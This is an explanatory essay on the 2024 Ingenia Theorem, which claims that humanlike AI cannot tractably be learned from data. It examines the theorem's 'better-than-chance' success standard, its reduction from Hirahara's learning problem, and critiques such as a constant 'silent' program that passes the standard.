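# The better-than-chance standard in the 2024 proof that humanlike AI cannot be learned from data

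## The 2024 theorem and where its standard of success comes in

A 2024 mathematical proof concludes that no practicable method of machine learning, which builds a program by fitting it to examples, can reliably produce a program that behaves like a human being. Under the proof's better-than-chance standard, a program counts as humanlike if it matches human behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. This low bar is meant to favour engineers, because a task that is out of reach under a lenient standard is also out of reach under a strict one.

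Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues named the result the Ingenia Theorem, after a fictional engineer in their paper, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. The paper appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior* in September 2024, after a 2023 preprint. Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest are cognitive scientists at Radboud University in Nijmegen. Their co-authors are Federico Adolfi, of a neuroscience institute in Frankfurt and the University of Bristol; Ronald de Haan, of the Institute for Logic, Language and Computation in Amsterdam; Antonina Kolokolova, a computer scientist at Memorial University of Newfoundland; and Patricia Rich, of the philosophy department at Bayreuth.

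### The claim the paper opposes

Many cognitive scientists hold that thinking is a form of computation, or can at least be understood as one. Van Rooij and colleagues accept this view, called computationalism, for the sake of argument, but they dispute an inference from it. If the mind computes, then a machine could in principle do what a mind does. From there, they say, the AI industry has moved to the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the breadth of a human mind, is feasible in practice and will inevitably arrive soon. They illustrate that breadth with a person who can play chess, work out why the opponent has left the room in anger, and later put the scene into a novel. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a typical forecast by the chief executive of Google DeepMind, that AI able to match humans at any task is five to ten years away.

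A theorem can bear on a forecast of this sort because the forecast calls humanlike AI "inevitable". Van Rooij and colleagues treat making humanlike AI as a search for an object in a space of possibilities. They argue that anyone who claims the search is bound to succeed must have a procedure that finds the object in a realistic amount of time whenever it exists. If no such procedure can exist, the claim of inevitability fails.

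That argument works if the word is taken in its strongest sense. But someone who predicts from past progress only that humanlike AI is likely within ten years has not promised a procedure that always works. The argument does not counter this weaker forecast, so the authors also claim that any system engineers build in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent capacity of a mind.

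The paper also has a constructive aim, which explains its title. In the 1970s and 1980s, many researchers used AI as a source of concepts and models for theories of the mind, and van Rooij and colleagues want to revive that use. They reject what they call makeism, the belief that building a piece of cognition is enough to explain it. Makeism presupposes that people can build cognition, and they use the theorem to attack that presupposition.

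### Dr. Ingenia's task

Dr. Ingenia is an imaginary AI engineer who sets out to build a humanlike AI by machine learning, under far better conditions than any real engineer has. Ingenia's data contain no measurement errors, irrelevant detail or sampling bias. Real engineers mostly train on internet material stripped of its context, and often cannot tell who produced an item or what that person was responding to. Ingenia may also use any learning method that exists now or that anyone will ever invent. A learning method here is a procedure that takes in examples and outputs a program, which then produces the behavior.

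Suppose Ingenia wants only a program that returns greetings. A *situation*, s, is whatever the person responds to. Three bits describe it here: whether the greeter is a colleague (0) or a stranger (1), whether it is morning (0) or evening (1), and whether the greeter speaks (0) or waves from across the street (1). Situation 000 is a colleague speaking in the morning. A *behaviour*, b, is what the person does in response. Three more bits encode eight possible behaviours. Four are saying "good morning" (000), saying "good evening" (001), saying "hello" (010) and waving (011). The other four are things nobody does in reply to a greeting, such as reciting a telephone number (101).

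Each situation has a set of *appropriate behaviours*, B_s, which are the behaviours that humans may display in it. In situation 000, the appropriate behaviours are "good morning" and "hello". For a spoken greeting in the evening they are "good evening" and "hello", and for a wave they are a wave and a shouted "hello". So in every situation two of the eight possible behaviours are appropriate. In the paper's general set-up, situations are strings of n bits, behaviours are strings of m bits, and each situation has at least one inappropriate behaviour.

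Ingenia's examples come from the *behaviour distribution*, D. Each draw pairs a situation with something that a person did in it. The pair (000, 010), for example, records that a colleague's morning greeting got the reply "hello". The draws follow human habits, so if people answer this greeting with "good morning" seven times in ten and with "hello" three times in ten, the examples will show the two replies in about that proportion. D may represent one person or a finite group of people. Van Rooij and colleagues assume only that some computation generates D, as computationalism holds. A program that behaves like D must therefore exist, and Ingenia has to find it or something close enough to it.

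The *size cap*, K, is the greatest length allowed for the learned program, and can be thought of as the computer memory Ingenia has for storing it. Ingenia may add memory and try again with a larger K. The cap hardly matters for the greetings. A table with one reply for each of the eight situations takes 24 bits, and a few dozen examples would fill it if no situation is rare. But describing a real situation takes far more than three bits. With 100-bit descriptions, the same kind of table would take up about 4 × 10³⁰ bits, which is more than any memory could hold. It would also have more rows than any supply of examples could fill. The learned program then has to be much shorter than the table, which is possible only if it exploits some regularity. In the greetings example, one regularity is that the first bit makes no difference, since colleagues and strangers get the same replies. The learning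 method has to discover such patterns from the examples.

Ingenia also chooses what kind of program to look for, such as neural networks. The authors require only that this kind be rich enough to express simple neural networks, logical circuits or finite-state machines (devices that step between a fixed number of internal states). They believe that human cognition would justify requiring the power to carry out any computation, but they use the weaker requirement. They also allow for the case in which every candidate program runs quickly, so the hardness they derive must come from the search for a good program rather than from slow programs.

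### The informal problem and its missing definition

Van Rooij and colleagues first informally state Ingenia's problem, which they call AI-by-Learning. Given a way of sampling from D, the task is to find an algorithm that outputs humanlike behaviours when run on different possible situations. They take "humanlike" to mean approximately like D, "for some meaning of 'approximate'".

The informal statement does not settle whether any of the following three programs for the greetings example is approximately humanlike. The first answers "hello" to everyone, which is appropriate in all eight situations. But people say "good morning" to a colleague seven times in ten and this program never does, so it is a poor match if we compare frequencies. The second replies suitably to every colleague but recites a telephone number to every stranger. Whether it is close to D depends on how common strangers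 are, and on whether we care about the average or the worst case. The third gives an appropriate reply three times in ten, compared with one time in four for a random pick among the eight behaviours.

An engineer can work with that vagueness by building the program and seeing whether people like it. A proof of impossibility has to rule out every way of succeeding, so it needs a definite line between success and failure. Where that line falls changes the problem. If any output counts as approximately humanlike, Ingenia's first program succeeds, so impossibility cannot be proved. If only an exact copy of D counts, a proof of impossibility would matter to few engineers, since they could answer that nobody needs an exact copy.

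The word "find" also has to be made precise. The examples are drawn at random, and an unlucky batch might contain only morning greetings, from which no method could learn what people say in the evening. A fair statement of the task must therefore specify how often the learning method has to succeed and how good its programs have to be when it does. The formal version of AI-by-Learning expresses the first as a success probability for the method and the second as a margin above chance for the program.

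### What the theorem claims

Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, such as n² or n³. For an input of 100 bits, n² is 10,000 steps, which a computer finishes at once. If the time grows exponentially, as 2ⁿ, the same input takes about 10³⁰ steps, or some 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Because the definition concerns growth, an intractable problem may still be easy when it is small, as the greetings are. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that AI-by-Learning may be solvable for trivially simple situations, but claim that the computation required becomes astronomical as situations approach the complexity of real life. The size at which that happens does not follow from the definition alone.

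According to the Ingenia Theorem, AI-by-Learning is intractable. This means that no polynomial-time learning method can, for every source of examples and every size cap, produce often enough a program within the cap that is approximately humanlike in the chosen sense. In its account of a talk by van Rooij, Neerlandistiek (2024) reported that, without additional assumptions about the class of models, learning a model of human cognition from examples, or even an approximation of one, is NP-hard.

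NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, even if finding one may take very long. An example is fitting a school's exams into a fixed number of slots without clashes. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it. The proof that AI-by-Learning is intractable assumes a slightly stronger claim, that no fast method exists even if it can make random choices.

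The usual way to prove a new problem hard is by *reduction*, which means showing that a fast method for it could be used to build a fast method for a problem already known to be hard. Here the known problem comes from *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, in which Hirahara (2022) proved that learning efficient programs from data is NP-hard. In the version that van Rooij and colleagues use, one has to tell data that some short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts noticeably better than guessing. They suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method, feed it such data as though they were records of human behaviour, and test the resulting program on fresh data. If a program does well in any of many attempts, the data were of the predictable kind, and otherwise they were not. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would thus solve Hirahara's problem quickly,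 so if that problem is intractable, no such method exists. The data in this construction need not resemble anything that people do, and Guerzhoy (2024) bases his objection to the theorem on this in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*.

The proof can infer the answer from the learned program only because the supposed method comes with a guarantee about the programs it returns. If "approximately humanlike" had no stated meaning, testing a returned program would not give the answer, and the proof would fail. The guarantee is the formal meaning of "approximate". The remaining questions are how van Rooij and colleagues defined the word and whether their definition is sensible.

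## What "non-negligibly better than chance" means

Van Rooij and colleagues define "approximately humanlike" by a score. A learned program's score is the share of situations in which it does something that a person might do there. The program passes if its score beats that of a blind guesser by a certain margin:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The learning method passes if it returns such a program with probability at least δ(n). The authors call this "an extremely low bar". How low it is depends on how small the margin can be and on what counts as guessing.

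### Reading the formula

A is the learned program, and A(s) is the behaviour it outputs in situation s. The left-hand side is the probability (Pr) that this behaviour is one of (∈) the appropriate ones when the situation is drawn at random from the behaviour distribution, so common situations count for more than rare ones. On the right-hand side, |B_s| is the number of appropriate behaviours and |B| is the number of all possible behaviours. Their ratio is the chance level, which is the probability of picking an appropriate behaviour when all behaviours are equally likely to be picked. The margin, ε(n), may depend on n, the number of bits in the description of a situation.

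In the greetings example, two of the eight behaviours are appropriate, so chance level is 25%. Suppose the eight situations are equally common and the margin is one percentage point, so a program needs 26% to pass. The program that recites a telephone number to every stranger but replies suitably to colleagues scores 50%, so it passes even though it never responds suitably to a stranger. The program that answers "hello" to everyone scores 100%.

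No program can score higher than that, although this one never says "good morning", the usual reply to a colleague in the morning. The formula uses only the list of appropriate behaviours, not how often people give each reply, so a reply that one person in a thousand would give earns as much credit as the usual one.

The success probability, δ(n), allows for unlucky batches of examples. If δ(n) is 1/100, the learning method may return useless programs 99 times in 100. Ingenia can compensate by running the method 300 times on fresh examples, testing every program it returns and keeping the best. The probability that at least one run succeeds is then about 95%. Van Rooij and colleagues use the same kind of repetition in their proof. When they list the concessions they make to Ingenia, they describe the required probability of success as "slightly higher than chance", but their formal definition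 does not compare δ(n) with any chance level. It requires only that δ(n) be non-negligible, in the same technical sense as the margin.

On the left side of the formula, Pr averages over all the situations s that D may supply. The s in |B_s| on the right side is outside that average, so it doesn't refer to any particular situation. The right side has a definite value only if |B_s| is the same in every situation. Van Rooij and colleagues say they assume this for simplicity.

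The number of appropriate behaviours, |B_s|, varies between real situations. A witness taking an oath, for example, has fewer acceptable replies than a guest at a party. If |B_s| is replaced with its average over situations, the ratio is still the blind guesser's score. If one behaviour in eight is appropriate in 90% of situations and seven in eight are appropriate in the other 10%, the blind guesser scores 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 7/8, or 20%. This variation doesn't affect the proof, because its data allow only two behaviours and every situation must have at least one appropriate and one inappropriate behaviour, so |B_s| is always 1.

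### How small a non-negligible margin can be

In complexity theory, "non-negligible" describes how fast a quantity shrinks as the problem size n grows, rather than whether it is large enough to matter, as in ordinary speech. A function of n is non-negligible if, for some fixed number d, it is at least 1/n^d once n is large enough. A margin that stays at one percentage point qualifies with d = 1, because 1/n is at most 0.01 once n reaches 100. A margin of 1/n⁴ qualifies with d = 4, and even 1/n¹⁰⁰ qualifies with d = 100. A negligible quantity eventually falls below 1/n^d for every d.

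In the version of Hirahara's problem that van Rooij and colleagues use, data count as unpredictable if no short program's score exceeds one half by more than 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to the success probability. They say this expression can be read informally as a negligible probability. If δ is one half, it equals 2^(−√n). The table compares 2^(−√n) with 1/n⁴ and gives roughly how many trials it takes to distinguish each margin from zero.

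| n | 1/n⁴ ("non-negligible") | Trials needed | 2^(−√n) ("negligible") | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁶ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻¹² | 10²⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10¹⁹ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10³² | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 10⁶⁰ |

At n = 100, the negligible margin 2^(−√n) is about 100,000 times larger than the non-negligible margin 1/n⁴, and at n = 1,000 it is still 300 times larger. The two are equal at about n = 1,900, and beyond that the non-negligible margin is larger. If the non-negligible margin were 1/n¹⁰ instead, they would be equal at about n = 20,500. If the task were to predict a fair coin, a program with the 1/n⁴ margin at n = 100 would be right 50.000001% of the time.

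The numbers of trials come from the statistical rule of thumb that detecting a margin ε takes on the order of 1/ε² trials. Suppose chance level is 50% and a program's true score is 51%. In 100 trials, a guesser will often get anywhere from 40 to 60 right, so the program's one-point advantage doesn't show. In 10,000 trials, which is 1/0.01², a guesser will usually get between 4,900 and 5,100 right and the program will average 5,100, so the difference is just about detectable. Halving the margin quadruples the number of trials needed. (If chance level is far below 50%, the guesser's results vary less and fewer trials are enough.) At n = 100 and a million trials a second, detecting the "negligible" margin would take about a second, and detecting the "non-negligible" one would take more than 300 years.

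This rule also explains why computer scientists draw the line where they do. Detecting a margin of 1/n^d takes about n^(2d) trials. That number is polynomial in n, so a tractable procedure can detect any non-negligible margin. For a one-megabyte photograph, which has about 8 million bits, the non-negligible margin 1/n⁴ is about 2 × 10⁻²⁸, while the negligible margin 2^(−√n) has more than 850 zeros after the decimal point. But confirming even the larger of these would take about 10⁵⁵ trials, so a margin can be detectable in theory even though nobody could ever detect it in practice.

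The standard therefore sets no numerical bar at any fixed n. Because it applies only "once n is large enough", a function's values at any finite number of sizes do not affect whether it is non-negligible. For example, a margin that equals 1/n⁴ for all n above 1,000,000 is non-negligible whether it is zero or forty percentage points up to that size. A program that scores half a percentage point above chance on situations of 10,000 bits would meet the zero margin but not the forty-point one. Testing an existing system at one size cannot show by itself whether the system meets the standard.

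Van Rooij and colleagues let ε(n) and δ(n) be any non-negligible functions, so their claim covers large margins as well as tiny ones. The margin is limited only because no program can score above 100%. If chance is one half, for example, no program can beat it by sixty percentage points. They exclude such cases by assuming that a program meeting the requirement exists.

### Guessing blindly and other baselines

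The margin is measured from chance level, so the score a program needs also depends on what a guesser would score. In the formula, the guesser picks uniformly from a list of all possible behaviours, so the guesser's score depends on how someone has drawn up the list. The greetings example used three bits, which gave eight behaviours. An engineer who used four bits would have sixteen, and the extra eight might all be things that nobody does in reply to a greeting. Chance level would fall from 25% to 12.5%, although people's greetings would not have changed. A program that scored 20% would fail with the three-bit list and pass with the four-bit list. Behaviour in general has no natural list, so whoever sets up the formal problem decides how finely to divide behaviour and how many absurd options to include. Each absurd option lowers the score a program needs.

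Someone who guesses uniformly also knows nothing about what people tend to do, and researchers often compare a program with a better-informed guesser. Suppose a person offered coffee can only accept or decline, and exactly one of the two is appropriate in each situation. If accepting is appropriate in 90% of situations, a uniform guesser scores 50%. Someone who knows the overall frequencies and accepts at random nine times in ten scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Someone who always accepts scores 90%. A program that scores 88% would be 38 points above the uniform guesser, six points above the guesser who follows the frequencies, and two points below the person who always accepts.

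Psychologists face the same difficulty when they measure how well two raters agree, and many use a statistic called Cohen's kappa. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance given how often each rater gives each answer, and divides the difference by its maximum possible value. If the program with a score of 88% also declines one time in ten, the expected agreement is 82%, and kappa is (88 − 82)/(100 − 82), or one third. The program that always accepts agrees with people 90% of the time, but its expected agreement is also 90%, so its kappa is zero.

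Kappa compares single answers, whereas AI-by-Learning has sets of appropriate behaviours, but one can adapt the idea by shuffling the program's outputs among the situations and counting how often they are still appropriate. A program that attends to the situation will do worse after the shuffle, and one that ignores it will do just as well. Comparing a program with this baseline tests whether it has learned *when* people do things. A program can also beat the uniform baseline by learning which things people do at all, which is much easier.

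### A program that always stays silent

The difference between these baselines becomes very large when the list of behaviours is long. The following argument rests only on the paper's definitions. Suppose that twenty bits encode a behaviour, giving 1,048,576 possible behaviours, and that 1,000 of them are appropriate in each situation. Chance level is about 0.1%. Suppose also that staying silent is one of the behaviours and is appropriate in, say, 2% of situations. A program that always stays silent scores 2%, which is about 21 times chance level and 1.9 percentage points above it. It passes with any margin smaller than 1.9 percentage points, including 1/n⁴ at every size in the table. The difference is also easy to observe, since in 300 situations the silent program will be right about six times and a blind guesser will probably never be right.

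A learning method can find this program by counting. If people stay silent in 1% of situations, a thousand examples will contain about ten silences. A method that returns the most frequent behaviour in its examples, whatever the situation, will return silence or something about as common. A behaviour that people show in 1% of situations must be appropriate in at least 1% of them, so the resulting program is well above chance level. The method runs quickly and doesn't use the descriptions of the situations.

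Silence is just one of the *constant programs*, which do the same thing in every situation. Each situation has 1,000 appropriate behaviours and so adds to the scores of 1,000 constant programs. The average score of all the constant programs is therefore 1,000 out of 1,048,576, which is exactly the chance level. In the greetings example, the constant programs for "good morning" and "good evening" each score 25%, "hello" scores 100%, waving scores 50%, and the four behaviours that nobody shows score zero. The average of the eight is 25%.

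Chance level is the average score of all constant programs, so the best constant program always scores at least that well. The two scores are equal only if every behaviour is appropriate equally often. This is implausible for human behaviour, because keeping quiet would have to be appropriate as often as reciting a particular telephone number.

Van Rooij and colleagues exclude what they call trivial algorithms, but this doesn't rule out the silent program. They exclude classes of algorithms, not individual programs, and any language that meets their minimum requirement can also express the silent program. For example, a neural network ignores its input if all its connection weights are zero. A circuit can have outputs fixed at 0 or 1, and a one-state finite-state machine can give the same output every time. One could add a rule against constant programs, but a program that stays silent in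 every situation except one would satisfy it and score practically the same.

A larger margin would exclude the silent program. It fails with a margin of ten percentage points, which is also non-negligible. But where guessing scores 0.1%, a program would then have to score 10.1%, about a hundred times the chance score, and that is much more than "slightly better than chance".

The silent program shows that a program can pass the better-than-chance standard by a small margin and have nothing humanlike about it, if the examples come from a source in which some responses suit many more situations than others, as human responses surely do. This does not refute the Ingenia Theorem. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, another version of his critique, points out that the paper's appendix requires the learning method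 to succeed "regardless of the distribution". Some distributions have no popular response to exploit, and the theorem needs only those.

### Requiring more than the best constant program

An obvious repair is to require the learned program to beat the best constant program, rather than the blind guesser, by ε(n). The silent program would then fail by definition. Whether the theorem would still hold depends on the reduction from Hirahara's problem, which has only two behaviours, 0 and 1.

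Let c be the score of the better of the two constant programs, "always 0" and "always 1". In each situation exactly one answer is right, so the two scores add up to 100% and c is at least one half. A program that meets the repaired standard, beating c by ε(n), therefore also beats one half by at least ε(n). The original proof uses only this property of the returned program to show that the data are of the predictable kind.

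The standard can be impossible to meet when one answer is much more common than the other. If c is 99% and the margin is two points, a program would need a score of 101%. The hypothetical method may then return anything, and we would learn nothing about the data from testing its output. The reduction therefore has to estimate c from a sample of the data before running the method. If c is noticeably above one half, the data must be of the predictable kind, because a very short program that always gives the more common answer scores c, and no short program does noticeably better than one half on unpredictable data. If c is close to one half, a perfect program beats it by almost fifty points. As long as the margin is comfortably below that, the method's guarantee holds and the rest of the proof goes through as before.

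The extra step takes only polynomial time, so for two behaviours the repaired problem is intractable on the same assumption as the original. The proof needs little change because neither answer was more common in Hirahara's unpredictable data. Hirahara (2022) hides the answers with a kind of encryption that is secure against short programs, and always giving the same answer to such data is no better than tossing a coin.

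The repair rules out programs that ignore the situation entirely, but the standard is still not demanding. Suppose that silence suits 2% of situations, none of them questions, that "yes" suits 1%, all of them questions, and that every other response suits fewer than 2%. A program that says "yes" to questions and otherwise stays silent scores 3%, one percentage point more than the best constant program, using only one fact about each situation, whether it is a question. Raising the baseline again, to the best program that uses one fact, would still let in programs that use two.

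### Whether the advantage fades in complex situations

A defender of the original standard might reply that the silent program benefits from simple situations. The theorem concerns what happens as n grows. If silence suits 2% of simple situations but a rapidly shrinking share of complex ones, its advantage over chance will eventually fall below the margin, and the program will no longer be a counterexample.

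The averaging argument shows that this reply requires more than silence becoming appropriate less often. If chance level stays the same, other behaviours must then become appropriate more often. The best constant program may change, but it still does at least as well as the average. Its advantage would disappear only if all of the million or so behaviours became appropriate in almost exactly the same share of situations.

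Rules and conventions prevent this. Guerzhoy mentions chess to show that human behaviour is highly structured, and the effect is easy to calculate on a chessboard. Describing a move by its start and end squares gives 64 × 64, or 4,096, pairs. Only 1,792 of these match the way some piece moves. No piece can go from a1 to b4, for example. Suppose people might play any of ten moves in each position, so that chance level is 10 out of 4,096, or 0.24%. The ten moves always come from the 1,792 possible ones, so a possible move is suitable in 0.56% of positions on average, and the one that is suitable most often is suitable in at least that many. A program that always names this move beats chance by at least 0.3 percentage points. Adding the history of the game or the players' clocks to the description of the position makes n larger, but this advantage doesn't shrink because the pieces still move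 in the same way.

A single behaviour that is never appropriate is enough to guarantee a non-negligible advantage over chance. Suppose the list of 1,048,576 behaviours, with 1,000 appropriate ones in each situation, includes one that nobody ever does. The remaining behaviours are then appropriate slightly more often on average than the full list, and the best of them does at least as well as that average. Its advantage over chance is therefore at least 1,000/(1,048,576 × 1,048,575), or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. This number is tiny, but it does not depend on n, and it exceeds 1/n⁴ for every n from 183 upwards.

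With a margin of 1/n⁴ and a success probability of 1/n⁴, Ingenia could therefore meet the whole standard for such a source without looking at any examples. Ingenia would pick one behaviour at random from the list and return the program that always does it. This method picks the best behaviour with a probability of at least 1 in 1,048,576, and that probability does not shrink as n grows. From n = 183 onwards, the method succeeds often enough, and by a large enough margin, to satisfy the definition, even though no practical test could detect so small an advantage.

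This conclusion depends on behaviours having a fixed length. Van Rooij and colleagues let situations grow while m, the number of bits in a behaviour, stays the same. The defender's reply is stronger if behaviours grow too. If behaviours are whole essays, for example, no single essay suits more than a tiny share of essay questions, and each added bit doubles the number of possible essays. The advantage that follows from one behaviour that nobody ever shows could then shrink exponentially. However, the list would presumably still contain some short stock responses, such as silence or "I don't know". The defender would have to show that the share of situations each of these suits, beyond chance level, falls faster than 1/n^d for every d. If that share only halved each time n doubled, the advantage would shrink like 1/n, which is non-negligible.

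To show this, one would first have to specify the human behaviour distribution at each n, including which situations of that length occur and how often. A longer description may just give more detail about the same scene, in which case neither people's responses nor the advantage of a stock response changes. It may also describe a longer conversation, and then the advantage could grow or shrink, since a person listening to a long story is mostly silent. Measurements at a few sizes would not be enough, because the definition concerns what happens beyond any given size. The defender would need a theory of how human responses spread out as situations become more complex, which Van Rooij and colleagues do not offer. Guerzhoy asks for something similar on other grounds, arguing that nobody can prove a reduction to a problem about human behaviour without a rigorous mathematical definition of D.

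## Why the low bar is offered as a concession

Van Rooij and colleagues set the bar low on purpose. They want a lower bound on the difficulty of building humanlike AI from human data, meaning the minimum amount of work that any method would need. To get one, they study a task they consider easier than the real one. They argue that if Ingenia cannot succeed in a realistic time with perfect data and such a low bar, a real engineer with worse data and a higher bar cannot either.

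By the same everyday reasoning, if nobody can swim across a certain lake in an hour on a calm day, nobody can do it in a storm. But the conclusion does not extend to someone with a boat, so the concession has to be weighed against anything a real engineer has that Ingenia lacks.

### The five conditions

The paper lists five conditions under which the theorem still holds:

- (a) Ingenia can draw examples at random and without bias.
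- (b) The data contain no noise, errors or irrelevant detail.
- (c) Ingenia may use any means of producing the AI, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- (d) Ingenia only has to produce, with a probability slightly higher than chance, a program that matches human behaviour slightly better than chance.
- (e) A program that meets these low requirements certainly exists.

Condition (d) is the better-than-chance standard, and condition (e) guarantees that some program within the size cap can meet it. The conditions on data and methods would help Ingenia whether the standard were low or high.

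The promise in (e) matters because computationalism implies that some program behaves as people do, but not that this program fits under the cap. If K were ten bits, Ingenia would fail because no program that short can do anything useful, which has nothing to do with learning. The promise guarantees that a suitable program exists under the cap, so Ingenia can fail only by not finding it.

### The reply that an approximation is enough

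Engineers often respond to an intractability proof by saying that they do not need an exact solution, and they are often right. Finding the shortest round trip through many towns is NP-hard, but if every road is equally long in both directions, a fast method from the 1970s always finds a route at most 50% longer than the shortest one. Engineers could give the same response to a theorem that only ruled out exact copies of human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues try to prevent that response by counting anything non-negligibly above chance as an approximation.

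Iris van Rooij had met the appeal to approximation before, in a dispute about theories of the mind. Many cognitive scientists model thinking as Bayesian inference, in which the mind works out how probable various explanations are, given the evidence. The calculation can be enormous. If a patient may have any combination of 30 illnesses, there are about a billion combinations to consider. Critics objected that brains cannot perform such calculations, and some modellers replied that brains only approximate them. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij (2011) rejected this reply in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure*. They cited proofs from computer science that approximating these calculations is intractable too, so saying that brains approximate does not by itself answer the objection.

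One result of this kind closely resembles the better-than-chance standard. Suppose a method has to state the probability of some event given the evidence. Always answering 50% takes no computation and is never wrong by more than 50 percentage points. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby (1993) proved in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks Is NP-Hard* that even guaranteeing an error of at most 49 points is NP-hard. So in that problem, too, any fixed improvement on always answering 50% is out of reach in the general case.

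Van Rooij and colleagues draw a different lesson from intractability in theories of the mind. If a theory says that people solve an intractable problem, their advice is to look for a minimal revision that makes the problem tractable and keeps the theory's main ideas. People evidently do what the theory is meant to explain, so the theorist must have described it too generally. The same reasoning does not show that AI-by-Learning is too general a description of what engineers do, because, unlike people's ability to think, engineers' ability to get humanlike behaviour out of data is in dispute.

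### The argument as premises

Laid out in steps, the reasoning behind the concession is as follows:

1. Any truly humanlike program would pass the better-than-chance standard.
2. The formal problem is in no respect harder than the problem that real engineers face.
3. No tractable method solves the formal problem, even with its low bar.

It follows that no tractable method gives real engineers truly humanlike programs.

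A method whose programs beat chance by forty points also beats it by one point, so if no fast method can manage one point, none can manage forty. This inference holds as long as the sources of examples and the size cap are the same for both bars.

The promise that a suitable program exists can break this condition, because the promise changes with the bar. Someone who must reach 100% is promised that a perfect program exists, while someone who must reach 51% is promised only that some program scores 51%. The second person may therefore face sources that the first never does.

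A high bar can be easier to meet than a low one if each applies only where some program can meet it. Suppose a situation is a string of 100 bits, and the right answer is "yes" if the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd. Each example then gives one linear equation about which positions count. About 110 examples are nearly always enough, and a computer can solve the equations quickly. Now suppose the hidden rule is right in only 60% of situations, and the exceptions follow no pattern. A program that scores 60% still exists, but some of the equations are now wrong, so solving them as before no longer works, and nobody knows a fast method for finding the rule. For this family of sources, it is easy to reach perfection wherever that is possible, but reaching even 51% wherever that is possible seems hard.

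A proof that the low-bar problem is intractable does not automatically cover the high-bar problem, but the proof of the Ingenia Theorem applies directly to high bars. It relies on Ingenia succeeding only on sources that have a perfect program within the size cap, and these sources satisfy the promise for every bar up to 100%.

### Humanlike behaviour that fails the low bar

Everything an exact copy of the source does is something that people may do in that situation, so it passes the standard with a score of 100%. Other cases are less clear, because the standard measures resemblance to whoever supplied the examples.

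Van Rooij and colleagues allow the behaviour distribution to represent a single person. Suppose the examples record whether one person, Anna, accepts coffee. She always accepts in the morning and always declines in the afternoon, and half of the offers come in the morning. Ben, who drinks coffee only in the afternoon, stands in for the learned program. He scores 0%, while a blind guesser scores 50%. If his habits were unrelated to Anna's, he would score 50% and still fail. Ben is as human as Anna, so if "truly humanlike" means "like a human being", the premise that every humanlike program passes is false.

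With a list of a million behaviours, Ben does much better. He only needs to do what Anna might do in a few situations in a hundred, and their shared manners ensure that he will. But because of the same conventions, a program that always stays silent also meets the standard.

A defender could insist that "truly humanlike" means close to this particular source, in which case Ben is not a counterexample. That makes the premise true by definition, but it narrows the conclusion to the claim that engineers cannot tractably learn to imitate Anna. The AGI forecasts that the paper opposes do not depend on imitating any one person.

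The other solution is to take the examples from a large group. Each member then scores 100%, because anything a member might do counts as appropriate. But the coffee example no longer fits the formal definition, which requires at least one inappropriate behaviour in every situation. In any given situation some people accept and others decline, so both responses are appropriate. For a large group, a choice between two responses fits the definition only where everybody agrees, as they might about whether 17 is prime. The proof uses choices of this kind, with two responses and one of them right.

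The paper's conclusion also covers "human-level" AI, which has people's abilities but need not share their habits. A program that does every sum correctly but answers in Roman numerals would score zero if it had to match people who write ordinary digits. Engineers could easily convert the numerals, but the example shows that a program can have people's abilities without behaving like them. A premise about humanlike programs therefore needs a further argument before it applies to human-level ones.

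### How the proof uses the bar

The third premise, that no tractable method solves the formal problem, rests on the reduction. The problem that van Rooij and colleagues take from Hirahara's work is called *Perfect-vs-Chance*. Its input is a number k and a way of drawing pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. One of two things is true of the pairs:

- In the *perfect case*, some efficient program of length at most k gives the right y for every x.
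- In the *chance case*, no program of length at most k, however slowly it runs, gives the right y with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to say which of the two cases applies. Van Rooij and colleagues call the problem "somewhat unnatural" and say it has no special connection to human cognition. They also warn against assuming that two such different cases must be easy to tell apart. If k is 1,000, there are about 10³⁰¹ candidate programs. Checking one against the data is quick, but in the perfect case the right program may be any of them, and the answers can look like coin tosses.

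Van Rooij and colleagues use a hypothetical fast method for AI-by-Learning to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. They treat each x as a situation and the two possible values of y as the only behaviours, and they set the size cap K to k. They test the returned programs on fresh pairs, because a program might have stored the pairs given to the method.

For example, suppose situations are 400 bits long, the margin is two percentage points, and the method succeeds once in 100 runs. If δ is one half, the best possible score in the chance case is about one part in a million above 50%. Suppose we run the method 500 times, test each program on 50,000 fresh pairs, and answer "perfect" if any of them gets more than 51% right. In the perfect case, the probability that none of the 500 runs succeeds is about 0.7%. In the chance case, a program gets above 51% by luck in about four tests out of a million, so the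 probability that any of the 500 does is about 0.2%. The answer is almost certainly correct in both cases.

The method is guaranteed to work only in the perfect case, where a suitable program exists. In the chance case, it doesn't matter what the method returns, because no program within the size cap can pass the test. The same procedure works for any non-negligible margin and success probability, since the number of runs and pairs it needs grows only polynomially.

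The bar can be so low because the two cases are so far apart. Suppose it were only known to be hard to tell data on which some short program scores perfectly from data on which short programs score up to 60%. A program that scored 55% could then turn up in either case, so finding one would not tell them apart. The proof would need a bar above 60%, and the theorem would not apply to an engineer content with 55%. With Hirahara's bound, any score clearly above 50% is enough to tell the two cases apart.

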